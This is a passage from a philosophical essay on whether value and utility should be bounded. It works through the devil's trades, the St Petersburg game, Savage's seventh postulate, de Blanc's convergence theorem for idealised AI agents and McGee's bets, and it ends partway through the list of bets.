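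A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked why each kind should have a ceiling at all. The logarithm of the number of lives also grows ever more slowly, yet it eventually exceeds any limit. The reader suspected that the limit came from the observer's perspective, since an impartial observer would welcome each new happy person however many similar ones existed. MacAskill says he chose some of the structure to avoid unwelcome results in population ethics. That may be a good reason to accept the structure, but then the examples about variety support only diminishing value, and the case for a limit rests on avoiding those results.

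*The Reified Referent*, a reply to the view, suggests another explanation of the preference for Variety, which is that variety may be useful for other ends, such as exploration. MacAskill accepts that it often is but thinks Homogeneity still seems worse when we set such benefits aside. It is hard to be sure we have done so, since people have never had to choose between worlds like these.

Suffering is a harder case for the view. By default, MacAskill treats good and bad experiences the same way, so the billionth copy of a life of torment adds almost nothing to how bad the world is. That is difficult to believe, and he admits that the implications for very bad worlds are hard to stomach.

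Someone enjoying a piece of music would not enjoy it less on hearing that an exact double had enjoyed it last week. A defender of diminishing value can agree. On her view, the second experience is as good for the listener as the first was for the double, but it adds less value to the world. She has to explain why an equally good experience would add less.

### Populations whose value levels off

Philosophers have also proposed that each extra life adds less value as the population grows, whether or not the lives are alike. Thomas Hurka coined the term "variable value" for such theories in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng explored one in 1989. They were responding to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If a population's value is its total welfare, then for any number of excellent lives, some much larger number of lives barely worth living is better.

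A simple theory in this family multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. Suppose the function is the asymptotic curve with a limit of 10 billion. Then 10 billion people at a welfare level of 100 have a value of about 632 billion. If everyone's welfare is 1, no population can have a value above 10 billion, so the 10 billion excellent lives are better than any number of lives at level 1.

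In the 1980s, Parfit and Jeff McMahan objected that average utilitarianism makes whether it is good to have a child depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* argues that, broadly speaking, this kind of objection applies to a theory to the extent that it violates separability. Someone who wants additional lives to matter less the more people there are has to accept that the number of people in ancient Egypt affects the value of a new life, though perhaps only slightly.

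Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give a reason to think this dependence often makes little difference in practice. Earth alone has had life for roughly 4 billion years, and at any time in its recent history has contained billions of mammals and trillions of vertebrates. When so many lives exist that we can't affect, many theories that violate separability give nearly the same verdicts as theories that satisfy it.

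The formula n/(1 + n) shows how this can happen. With nobody else in the world, twenty new lives are worth only slightly more than ten. With a million others, they are worth almost exactly twice as much as ten. The agent then treats small numbers of new lives as if each counted equally, although value is still capped. She won't take every long shot, since no number of new lives is worth more than about a million times as much as one. (On the asymptotic curve, a certain background population makes no such difference. That agent treats new lives equally only when their number is small compared with M.)

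Forethought applies the same reasoning to the whole universe. If value has a limit and the universe is vast, everything humanity could do might change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small stretch. A limit on the value of the universe might then never affect a human decision. One could make the limit matter by applying it only to the difference humanity makes, but Forethought thinks such views face major problems.

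Bad lives raise a further difficulty. In Forethought's example, goods and bads level off separately at the same rate, and a civilisation fills 10^22 star systems with happy people, except for one that is full of misery. If one happy system already has more than half of the greatest possible positive value, the miserable system has more than half of the greatest possible negative value, so the civilisation achieves less than half of the value it could have. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how terrible things can be especially implausible. Letting only goods level off avoids that limit, but it gives rare suffering even more weight as the civilisation grows.

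### What people report about imagined utopias

Some people believe that value has a limit because it seems so to them. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes an attempt to imagine better and better worlds, by adding happy people or by making one person extremely happy. Each change seemed to its author to bring the world closer to an optimum. A person who cared only about the number of paper clips would not have this experience, because another clip would always be an equal improvement. The author allows that other people's values may be different.

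Introspection of this sort is weak evidence for a limit, because value may keep increasing after we can no longer imagine the increase. Few people can picture the difference between a billion happy lives and a trillion. Someone who values n lives at the square root of n would also notice that each additional life adds less value than the last, even though the total value has no upper limit.

One commenter on the post also finds it intuitive that things can't keep getting better without limit, but wonders whether this intuition merely reflects the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to good things. Forethought describes a similar bias. People often think that one more thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then get it and find that much could still be improved. If the same would happen in a world that now seems ideal, it may be possible to improve that world more than we realize.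 So people probably place the limit too low, but this doesn't show that there is no limit.

Another commenter argues that believing in a limit low enough to matter in practice looks like scope insensitivity, the failure to respond to differences between large numbers, while an extremely high limit makes no practical difference. The author places the limit far, but not wildly far, above the good futures that humanity might hope for. A limit at that height would not affect ordinary choices but would still rule out the largest promised rewards.

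The same commenter worries that someone approaching the limit would care less and less about anything new, and would end up inactive, in a state of "utility death". But an agent near the limit still has a great deal to lose, even though she has almost nothing to gain. She might be indifferent to another million happy lives and still work hard to protect those that exist.

The case for a limit is better for some goods within a single life. Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for the classic statement of the view that extra years of happy life have bounded value. They are sceptical of this view and think a limit is less plausible for other goods. Even if Williams is right about one person's years, a world could still become better without limit by containing more people.

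### How far the comparison with apples holds

Doubts about whether value can be counted do not favour the capped hypothesis. If value levels off, later lives add smaller amounts than earlier ones, and this assumes that value comes in amounts just as much as the claim that each life adds the same amount. The Saturation View puts a limit on value, yet the Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* still criticises it for treating experience as a map that one can measure and score. Someone who thinks value does not come in amounts should reject both hypotheses.

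The comparison with apples works well for someone who accepts separability for happy lives. She can count lives of a given quality as the apple-maximiser counts apples, and treat a possible physical limit on their number the same way. She doesn't need to think that every good thing can be given a number.

The comparison with an apple-maximiser is less useful to someone who is unsure about separability. More physics might settle whether the next apple is possible, but to decide whether the next happy life matters as much as the last, she would have to consider cases like Monton's orphans and the world of identical copies. The comparison doesn't help with those cases, because the apple-maximiser's aim already counts every apple equally.

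## Reasons for leaving utility unbounded

Bounding utility lets an agent turn down long shots even if value has no limit. Such a bound has drawbacks, most of which also apply if value itself levels off. The calculations below mostly use the earlier curve, M(1 − e^(−n/M)), which approaches a limit of M.

### Happy days at a constant rate

If a theory requires everyone to have bounded utility, it implies that a person is irrational if they value each happy day as much as the last and are neutral about risk, as in Baker's example. It is hard to say what mistake such a person is making.

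In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man. Goodsell (2023) adds in *Unbounded Utility* that money is not an end in itself. The rich man has already bought what he needs most, so he spends the next thousand on something less important. Nothing similar explains why the ten-thousandth happy day should count for less than the first, if it is just as happy.

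This is an objection to the claim that everyone must have bounded utility. A person who cares less about later days may also be rational, so the objection doesn't show that anyone must have unbounded utility.

The person who values days at a constant rate may also have a limit without knowing it. If her utility follows the asymptotic curve with a limit of 100 million days, the last day of an 80-year life (about 30,000 days) adds 99.97% as much as the first, and she could not notice the difference. To have unbounded utility, she must extend her judgement to lives far longer than anyone has lived.

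### The devil's fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
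|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^−21 |

Each trade looks favorable, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. The devil could continue until the chance of survival was as small as he liked, so anyone who always accepts ends up a fanatic. To avoid this, she must either give up transitivity or refuse a trade at some point. Beckstead and Thomas call such a refusal "timidity".

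An agent with bounded utility eventually refuses to trade. Suppose M is 1,000 years, so her utility can never exceed 1,000. She makes the first four trades, which give her a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years and an expected utility of 995.96. The fifth would give her a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, but a 99.5% chance of anything is worth at most about 995.01 to her. She therefore declines, and would do so even if the devil offered 10^50,000 years at those odds.

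Even if each trade reduced the probability by only a billionth, she would still refuse every larger prize once she had a ticket for about 20,700 years. However small the loss of probability, there is a point beyond which no gain can make up for it.

One could reply that 10,000 happy years is already an enormous prize, so even a slightly smaller chance of it is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a case in which the prize is unlikely from the start. A machine will save 1,000 lives if someone draws the golden ticket in a raffle, which has a probability of 0.1. An engineer can modify the machine to save 10,000 lives, but the change adds a 1% chance of a fault that leaves it saving only 999. A second modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998.

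Each modification multiplies the lives saved by ten in a case with a probability of 0.099, and costs one life in a case with a probability of 0.001. It is hard to see how that could fail to be an improvement. But after a thousand modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. An agent with a limit of 100 lives prefers the original machine, which has an expected utility of almost exactly 10, while no 9.9% chance can be worth more than 9.9. She must therefore reject one of the modifications, and in fact she rejects the second. She would rather avoid a 0.1% chance of losing one life than have a 9.9% chance of saving 90,000 more. (A limit this low keeps the arithmetic short. With a higher limit, the same problem arises for a machine that saves more lives to begin with.)

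Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the trades as a whole may seem foolish only because we can't comprehend such large prizes. But the same doubt applies to single trades late in the sequence. Nobody has a clear idea of how 10^401 happy years differ from 10^400, so our confidence in the 401st trade may just carry over from the early ones. This helps defend a very high limit more than a limit of 1,000 years, because people can make some sense of the difference between 10,000 years and 100,000.

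### Large differences that disappear

Baker describes an agent who has a credence of 0.49 in one moral theory and 0.51 in another. The agent must choose between an option worth 100,000 if the first theory is true and an option worth 10,000 if the second is true. Each option is worth nothing otherwise. Their expected values are 49,000 and 5,100, and Baker thinks the agent should clearly take the first.

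Now suppose that her utility for an amount x is 100 × tanh(x/100). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off just below 1, so her utility can't exceed 100. Both prizes are large enough that each has a utility of about 100. The first option then has an expected utility of about 49 and the second about 51, so she should choose the second. She follows the slightly more probable theory even though ten times as much is at stake on the other.

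She could correct this verdict by raising her limit. With a limit of 100,000, the prizes have utilities of about 76,200 and 9,970, and the first option wins easily. But if both prizes become a hundred times larger, their utilities are nearly equal again, and the second option wins. As Baker says, choosing a different function only changes where the problem arises.

Someone who thinks value itself has a limit can object to this description. If value never exceeds 100, no option can be worth 100,000, and the curve doesn't leave out any difference in stakes. So the example is mainly a problem for an agent who believes one prize is ten times as good as the other but still gives them almost the same utility.

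Another example works against both kinds of bound, because it counts lives. Goodsell repeats an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, which can be illustrated with an M of 10 billion happy lives and a chocolate bar that adds a millionth as much as a happy life. A fair coin decides between two worlds. Heads gives a world with one happy person, and tails gives a world with 37 trillion people, all but 370 billion of whom will die painlessly as babies. We can either give the lone person a chocolate bar if the coin lands heads, or save all the babies if it lands tails.

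The 370 billion survivors already bring the world so close to the limit that everyone else together could add less than a millionth of a unit. The chocolate bar would add a millionth with the same probability, so the agent should choose the chocolate. Goodsell calls this judgement ridiculous. It seems wrong because the babies would lose just as much by dying in a populous world as in an empty one. A defender of bounded utility can reply that few decisions involve 370 billion people, but that does not address the babies' loss.

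### Ancient Egypt

If an agent bounds the total number of happy lives that count, past ones included, how much a new life adds can depend on how many there have already been. Wilkinson argues that the agent would then have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. This problem arises because bounded utility conflicts with separability, and it resembles Parfit and McMahan's objection to average utilitarianism.

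Suppose someone's utility for a total of n happy lives, past ones included, is n/(n + 100 billion), which never reaches 1. She can create 10 billion happy lives for sure or take a 25% chance of creating 50 billion. She should choose the certain option if fewer than 50 billion happy people have already lived, and gamble if more have. A historian's new estimate of past populations could therefore reverse her decision.

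*How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, an online discussion of Wilkinson's argument, considers several ways to avoid its conclusion. The original poster hoped to use the philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which compares options by averaging the differences between their outcomes. Ancient Egypt is the same whichever option the agent takes, so it seems it should cancel out. A commenter replied that this theory agrees with ordinary expected utility whenever the expectations are finite. The agent has to apply her utility function to each total before subtracting, so the utility a new life adds still depends on the total it is added to.

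A more promising suggestion is that the past might shrink every possible gain in the same proportion, which would leave her choice unchanged. This happens on the asymptotic curve, where b past lives multiply every gain by e^(−b/M). She doesn't need to know b, as long as it is independent of how her options will turn out.

However, among smooth curves, only straight lines and curves of this exponential form have the property, so she must adopt one particular shape to avoid the objection. If we extend that curve to negative totals, it falls without limit, so an agent who also wants a limit on how bad outcomes can be can't use it.

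It also doesn't help when facts about the past are connected with what her options achieve. In a case Beckstead and Thomas call "Lingering doubt", a utopia's historians have good evidence that life was always wonderful, but they can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. The utopians can choose either a modest benefit for everyone alive if the records are true, or a similar benefit for a few people if the records are fake.

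Suppose that each benefit is worth 1 unit, that the first plan helps 10 billion people and that the second helps ten. If the records are true, the past has a total value of 30 times M, where M is far greater than 10 billion. Each benefit then counts for only e^(−30) of what it would in an empty world, and all 10 billion together add less than a thousandth of a unit. If the records are fake and the world is near the start of the curve, the ten benefits add almost 10 units. The utopians should therefore help the ten people if their credence in the conspiracy is above roughly one in ten thousand. An unlikely hypothesis can thus determine what they should do, which is the problem bounded utility was supposed to prevent.

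### Not knowing how near the limit is

The same thing can happen within a single life. The online discussion describes a puzzle by someone called Benya, in which a person has lived happily for so long that her utility is close to its limit. A mugger tells her that her memories are false and that she is much younger than she thinks. He offers to greatly extend her life for five dollars.

Suppose her limit is 1,000 years and she remembers 20,000. If her memories are accurate, nothing can add more than about 0.000002 to her utility. If they are false and she has lived only 20 years, a long enough extension would add about 980. Even if she thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the mugger is telling the truth and will keep his promise, his offer is worth about 0.00098. That is about 475 times the most she could still gain if her memories are accurate. So she should pay him, although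 her bounded utility was meant to protect her from such offers.

She would refuse if the probability were low enough, for example one in a trillion. But the longer the life she remembers, the less she has to lose by paying, so for any probability above zero, some remembered life is long enough to make paying worthwhile.

Commenters in the discussion reply that these situations are far-fetched. A bound can be very high, and one of them points out that if all the welfare in ancient Egypt counts as one unit, the limit might still be above 10^100. Hardly any universe would come near that limit, so an agent would rarely have reason to wonder whether she was close to it. This is a good reply to worries about ordinary choices, but it only works if the limit is very high.

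### Better for everyone, yet worse

Petra Kosonen's 2022 doctoral thesis argues that bounded utility can require choosing what is worse in prospect for everyone affected. The principle this violates is called ex ante Pareto. It holds that if one option gives each person a better prospect than another does, it is the better option. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out.)

A case adapted from Goodsell shows how this happens. Ten billion people, divided into a billion groups of ten, will die unless an agent acts. She can either save one person from each group for sure or toss a single coin that saves everyone on heads and no one on tails. To make the comparison fair to individuals, suppose that the first plan selects each group's survivor by lot. Each person then has a 10% chance of surviving under the first plan and a 50% chance under the second.

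If her utility follows the asymptotic curve with a limit of a billion lives, the first plan has a utility of 632 million and the coin toss has an expected utility of just under 500 million. So she should choose the first plan, although each person in danger would be five times as likely to survive under the coin toss.

On this curve a fixed background population makes no difference, so she should choose the first plan even if another 50 billion people are safe whatever she does. Humanity would then be in no danger, so one couldn't defend her choice in that case by saying that it would be uniquely terrible if everyone died and that the first plan rules this out.

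Her choice depends on whether the groups share a coin. If she could toss a separate coin for each group, about 5 billion people would almost certainly survive, giving a utility of about 993 million, and she should prefer the coins. Yet each person's chance of survival is 50% whether she tosses one coin or a billion. A defender can reply that the number of people who die together matters, and that we can't see this by considering each person's prospects separately. That reply may justify giving up a little expected survival to avoid a shared disaster, but it is much less convincing when each person's chance falls from 50% to 10%.

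### A limit on how bad things can be

A fully bounded utility function has a floor as well as a ceiling, and the floor produces some of the worst results. The online discussion quotes an example in which a coin flip brings one day of happiness on heads and a trillion days of torture for everyone on tails. If a trillion days of torture is close to the floor, making it last forever lowers utility only slightly, so the agent would accept that change in return for a second day of happiness on heads.

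Forethought raises a similar problem for bounded views that add up goods and bads separately. In a world that is already terrible, such a view could recommend adding a vast amount of suffering to gain a small amount of happiness. Adding goods and bads together before applying the limit doesn't solve the problem. The agent would then accept a gamble with an even chance of either vastly more suffering or enough happiness to make up for the existing suffering.

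She could remove the lower bound on her utility and keep the upper bound. But then, for any guaranteed harm and any positive probability, some disaster is so bad that she would accept the harm to avoid that chance of the disaster. A mugger who could no longer persuade her with promises could use threats instead.

If utility is bounded above but not below, human extinction can also look attractive, as Forethought notes. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the best future 1 and the worst −10,000. If survival leads to either the best or the worst future, extinction has the higher expected value whenever the probability of the worst is above 1 in 10,001. An agent whose utility is also unbounded above need not reach this result, because the best future could be good enough to outweigh the risk.

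### The whole universe or the difference someone makes

The limit discussed so far applies to whatever total the agent cares about. If that total is the value of the whole universe, a limit would hardly affect human choices, as MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought argue in *No Easy Eutopia*.

For example, suppose the limit for the universe is 10^30 happy lives and humanity could create at most 10^24. The last of those lives would add 99.9999% as much utility as the first. An agent with this limit would give up a guaranteed 10^20 lives for a 1% chance of 10^24, just as an agent with no limit would. In any choice that humans could face, she avoids nearly all the strange verdicts above, but she also takes nearly all the gambles the limit might have been meant to prevent.

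The limit affects more choices if it applies to the difference humanity makes. This also avoids the problem about ancient Egypt, since nothing we do now changes how many people lived there. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that limiting the difference humanity makes can violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. It seems hard to deny that the dominant prospect is better, whatever one's attitude to risk.

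Suppose a distant galaxy contains 0, 10 billion or 20 billion happy people, each with a probability of one third. Plan A adds 10 billion people here whatever the galaxy contains. Plan B adds 31 billion if the galaxy is empty and 1 billion otherwise. (Perhaps its success depends on some physical fact that also affects whether life arises there.)

| People in the distant galaxy (billions) | Total with plan A | Total with plan B |
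|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 |
| 20 | 30 | 21 |

Plan A gives an equal chance of 10, 20 or 30 billion people, and plan B gives an equal chance of 11, 21 or 31 billion. Plan B therefore stochastically dominates plan A, and anyone who cares only about the total should choose plan B, whether or not her utility is bounded.

If the agent applies the asymptotic curve, with a limit of 10 billion, to the number of people each plan adds, plan A has a utility of about 6.3 billion because it always adds 10 billion people. Plan B has an expected utility of only about 3.8 billion, because most of its benefit comes in one large amount that the curve discounts heavily. The agent should therefore choose plan A, even though plan B gives the universe a better set of chances.

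She can defend this by saying that she cares about what humanity contributes as well as how good the universe is. But then it matters whose contribution she counts. If a million donors each apply the limit to their own small gifts, they will all treat lives as having constant value. If they apply it to what they achieve together, they may already be near the limit and prefer much safer projects. The people they help would be the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why the choice of project should depend on how the donors group themselves.

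### A very high limit

Many of these examples are less troubling if the limit is so high that nobody will come near it. Any finite limit also makes fanaticism false, so a high limit might seem to keep the benefit of bounding utility without the drawbacks.

The devil's trades show how much of the benefit remains. The table shows where an agent stops trading if she starts with one year for sure and her utility follows the asymptotic curve.

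| Limit M (years) | Trades she makes | Chance of getting anything |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 4 | 99.6% |
| 10^10 | 11 | 98.9% |
| 10^100 | 101 | 90.4% |
| 10^1,000 | 1,001 | 36.7% |
| 10^10,000 | 10,001 | 0.0045% |

With a limit of 10^10,000 years, she eventually stops, so she is not a fanatic by the definition. But by then she has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for a chance of less than one in 20,000 of a much longer one.

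A limit also protects large sure goods better than small ones. When a sure good's value v is small compared with the limit M, the agent will refuse any gamble whose chance of success is below about v/M. Suppose M is 10^15 happy lives, high enough that the first 10 trillion lives count almost equally. If she can save 10 trillion lives for sure, she will refuse any gamble with less than about a 1% chance of success. If she can save only ten, she may accept a chance of one in 10^13, provided the prize is large enough. Since a wallet is worth far less than ten lives, a mugger could get hers even if she thought his story much less likely than that.

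MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a choice that shows why someone might want a lower limit. One option guarantees a "common-sense utopia", in which about a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives in our solar system. The other has a 0.001% chance of one of the best futures humanity could achieve, spread across the reachable universe, and otherwise leads to extinction. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, the gamble has a much higher expected value. Many people would still prefer the guaranteed utopia.

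To be sure of preferring a guaranteed utopia to a 0.001% chance of something better, however good, an agent must set her limit below about 100,000 times the value of that utopia. A civilisation with equally good societies around a million stars would then already have more than 99.99% of all the utility it could ever have. It should therefore refuse a one-in-ten-thousand risk of losing everything, even if success would fill every other star system in the reachable universe, which contains about 10^22 stars, with happy people. If she raises the limit far enough to make that risk worth taking, she must also give up the guaranteed utopia for a 0.001% chance of a good enough outcome.

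## Reasons for bounding utility

An agent with unbounded utility doesn't have to decide where to set a limit, but she faces other difficulties, most of which begin with a game that Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738.

### A game better than any of its prizes

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If the first tails comes on toss n, the player gets a prize worth 2^n. Suppose the prizes are happy years, and the player values every year equally. She has a 1/2 chance of 2 years, a 1/4 chance of 4 years, a 1/8 chance of 8 years, and so on. Each possible length of game adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected number of years. Since there is no longest possible game, the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite even though every prize is finite.

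Bernoulli's prizes were sums of money, and he replied that money has diminishing utility. If the utility of x ducats is the logarithm of x, a game that pays 2^n ducats is worth only 4 ducats to someone who owns nothing else. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so large enough prizes still produce infinite expected utility, as in a game that pays 2^(2^n) ducats. Karl Menger saw in 1934 that one can construct such a game for any utility function without an upper limit.

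The game is better than every prize it could give. Suppose a shorter version stops after N tosses and gives nothing if no tails has appeared. Its expected value is N years. The full game never gives less than the shorter one and sometimes gives more, so for every N, it must be better than any sure prize of fewer than N years.

This leads to odd behaviour. Suppose a player has just won 1,024 years. She would gladly give them back, and pay a fee as well, for a fresh ticket, and she would do the same whatever she had won. She can foresee this before the first toss, so it seems she should agree in advance to pay the fee and exchange her ticket for another exactly like it.

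Infinite expectations also hide differences that seem obvious. Suppose she may play only if a separate coin lands heads, and otherwise gets nothing. Each term in the sum is now 1/2 instead of 1, but the sum is still infinite. If she ranks options only by their expected value, she has no reason to prefer playing for certain to a 50% chance of playing.

The problem also affects choices that have nothing to do with coins. Any positive chance of such a game makes an option's expectation infinite, just as slowly falling credence over higher caps made the expectation for apples infinite. If she can't rule out that chance for any of her options, they all rank equally, as in Pascal's Wager.

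With bounded utility, none of this happens. On the asymptotic curve with a limit of 1,000 years, the game is worth about the same as 10 years for certain, and a 50% chance of playing it has half the utility of playing it. The limit can also be extremely high, because each doubling of the limit adds only about one year to what the game is worth. With a limit of 10^100 years, the game is worth about 332 years. The game is therefore a reason to have some limit, but it doesn't require one low enough to affect ordinary choices.

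### Staking a long and happy life

The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection to unbounded utility that doesn't depend on infinite games, which Lehmann summarises in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, there is an outcome so good that an agent should trade a long and happy life for a gamble that offers that probability of the outcome and otherwise immediate death. If the probability is one in a billion and death has a utility of 0, the outcome must have more than a billion times the utility of that life. Aumann found this so unreasonable that he took it as a reason to bound utility.

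Aumann's gamble involves only one choice, and hardly anyone is tempted to take it. The devil's trades leave a person in much the same position, but each one looks attractive when he offers it.

How bad this is depends on who would benefit from the prize. Goodsell states unbounded utility as a moral hypothesis, according to which some outcomes are so important that even a minuscule chance of them is worth sacrificing one's life for. This is very hard to accept if the prize is more years for oneself. But a one-in-a-billion chance of rescuing a hundred billion strangers saves a hundred people on average, and some would think the sacrifice admirable even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing. Aumann's objection is therefore more persuasive about what a person should want for herself than about what is morally better.

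Lehmann replies that the argument doesn't work against *infinite* utilities. If a long and happy life has infinite utility, and nothing is better, no prize could make it worth giving up. This reply requires rejecting continuity, because no gamble between such a life and death is exactly as good as an intermediate outcome of finite utility.

In Lehmann's own example, a patient will die within weeks unless she has an operation, which will either give her a long and happy life or kill her at once. If the long life has infinite utility and the remaining weeks have finite utility, she should have the operation even if its chance of success is one in a googol. Lehmann thinks this preference need not be irrational. But his reply rules out risking a long life on a gamble with a tiny chance of success only by implying that it is worth risking everything else for a tiny chance of a long life.

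### Savage's seventh postulate

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences among "acts". An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, as a bet on a race assigns a payment to each possible winner. According to Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993), Savage did not foresee that his axioms imply bounded utility; he and Peter Fishburn discovered this later.

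Savage's first six postulates guarantee that an agent ranks acts with finitely many possible consequences by expected utility, and they allow utility to be unbounded. His seventh postulate, P7, extends the ranking to acts with infinitely many consequences. Roughly, under P7, if you find an act g at least as good as each consequence that another act f might have, you must find g at least as good as f. A matching clause covers the case where g is no better than any of f's consequences. P7 is hard to deny, because if you would rather have g than anything f could give you, it is unclear why you would want f.

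The proof can use the St Petersburg game.

1. Suppose utility has no upper limit. Let f be the game described above. It is better than any fixed number of years.
2. Let g be the same game with one change. It pays 3 years instead of 2 if the first toss lands tails. It is also better than any fixed number of years.
3. Since g is better than anything f might pay, P7 makes g at least as good as f. Since f is better than anything g might pay, P7 also makes f at least as good as g. They are therefore equally good.
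4. But g pays more than f if the first toss lands tails, and the same otherwise. By Savage's other postulates, g is strictly better. This contradicts step 3.

Someone could reject P7 and keep the other axioms, but then expected utility might not rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes as the agent does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, the other standard foundation for expected utility, has the same limitation, because its usual form covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. An agent could decide to consider only such gambles, but if she can't rule out any number of people ever living, even an ordinary decision is a gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

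### Ranking fewer gambles

Wakker thinks Savage's mistake was to require completeness over all acts, rather than to assume P7. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two functions from states of the world to consequences, however far-fetched. If utility is unbounded, some of these functions have infinite or undefined expected utility, and Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank them all.

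His own theorem gives up completeness and keeps versions of Savage's other postulates, with P7 adapted to the smaller set of acts. The agent has to rank all acts with finitely many consequences, but only some of the rest. Two further conditions restrict which others she can include:

- Each must be exactly as good as some act with finitely many consequences. This excludes the St Petersburg game, which is better than all of them.
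- If one of them is better than some act with finitely many consequences, it must still be better after we reduce every payoff above some high level to that level. A matching condition covers very bad payoffs.

Under these conditions, the agent ranks everything in the set by expected utility, every expectation is finite, and utility can be unbounded. For example, if the prize in the coin game is 1.5^n years instead of 2^n, there is still no largest prize, but the expected value is 3 years.

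Goodsell describes a stricter restriction, which he attributes to von Neumann and Morgenstern among others. On this view, outcomes can be arbitrarily good, but no single gamble can have arbitrarily good payoffs. This restriction would exclude even the harmless 1.5^n game. In every choice she faced, the agent would have to be certain of some finite limit on how well it could turn out.

Completeness is a fairly easy assumption to give up. Wakker regards it as the most questionable condition in decision theory, and cites Aumann as sharing his doubts. But giving it up helps only if the agent's real options have finite expectations, which requires her credences to fall fast enough as the possible prizes grow. Declining to think about St Petersburg games isn't enough, since any chance of one, however small, makes an option's expectation infinite.

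### Agents that consider every computable world

Some open-minded agents have credences that can't fall fast enough. A theorem to this effect appears in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, by de Blanc (2009), which concerns an idealised artificial agent. The agent takes an action, receives a perception, takes another action, and so on forever. An environment is a rule that determines what the agent perceives after any series of actions, and it is computable if a computer program could apply the rule. De Blanc assumes four things:

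- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability.
- There is a way to calculate, from the program for an environment, a positive number that its probability doesn't fall below. For instance, the agent might number all programs and give the i-th one a weight of 1/2^i.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find finite strings of perceptions that guarantee as much of it as one likes.

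So the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, expected utility is always undefined. More experience doesn't help, because the theorem still applies after any finite number of observations.

The proof depends on how fast utilities can grow compared with how fast probabilities shrink. A short program can produce a gigantic number, just as "ten to the power of ten to the power of a hundred" takes few words to write. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces before stopping. B grows so fast that it exceeds any given computable function at infinitely many values of n. De Blanc constructs a series of environments whose utilities keep pace with B. The agent's probabilities for these environments have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink as fast as B grows. Infinitely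 many of the environments therefore have a utility greater than one divided by their probability. Each adds at least 1 to the expected utility, as each toss does in the St Petersburg game.

This makes it harder to avoid the problem by giving larger promises lower credence. If an agent's credence in a promise of 2^N units is 4^(−N), the promise's expected value is 2^(−N), which shrinks as the promise grows. But if N is a googol, a short program can specify the promise, so an agent like de Blanc's gives it a far higher credence than 4^(−N).

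De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the problem. One is to bound utility, which he thinks may be the simplest. Another is to let utility depend on more than perceptions, which is attractive in its own right. De Blanc compares his assumption that utility depends only on perceptions to supposing that a person cares about her perceptions of her family and not about her family. The theorem doesn't cover people who care about the world itself, although he suspects that one could extend it to more kinds of utility function.

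Utility could also be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a series of perceptions were the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility would be unbounded but its expectation would be finite. It is hard to see why anyone would want such a utility function. Finally, the agent could give zero credence to some computable environments.

Some people think that unbounded utility needs only this last restriction, or a steep penalty on high-stakes hypotheses. When a reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* suggested keeping expectations finite, the reply was that this would require very strange starting credences that penalised things merely for being big. That objection is fair for universes, since a universe with a googol people isn't obviously a googol times less likely than a smaller one.

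A penalty on *influence* is easier to defend. In a universe of N people, only a few can be in a position to decide what happens to all N, so an agent might put her chance of being one of them at about 1/N. The expected number of people who depend on her then stays small, however large N is. But the expected value of the whole universe can still be infinite. And if a great many people there face the same choice and reason the same way, she may have to consider what they will all do together, which makes the stakes enormous again.

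### McGee's bets

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines Vann McGee's argument that an agent with unbounded utility is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Declining to rank infinite gambles doesn't answer this argument, because each bet has only a few possible payoffs.

This version uses stakes that keep the arithmetic simple. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the agent can bet units of utility.

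- **Bet 1:** she wins 2 if the first toss lands tails, and loses 1 if it lands heads.
- **Bet 2:** she loses 3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and wins 8 if it comes on toss 2. Otherwise the bet is off.
- **Bet 3:** she loses 9 if the first tails comes on toss 2, and wins 26 if it comes on toss 3. Otherwise the bet is off.

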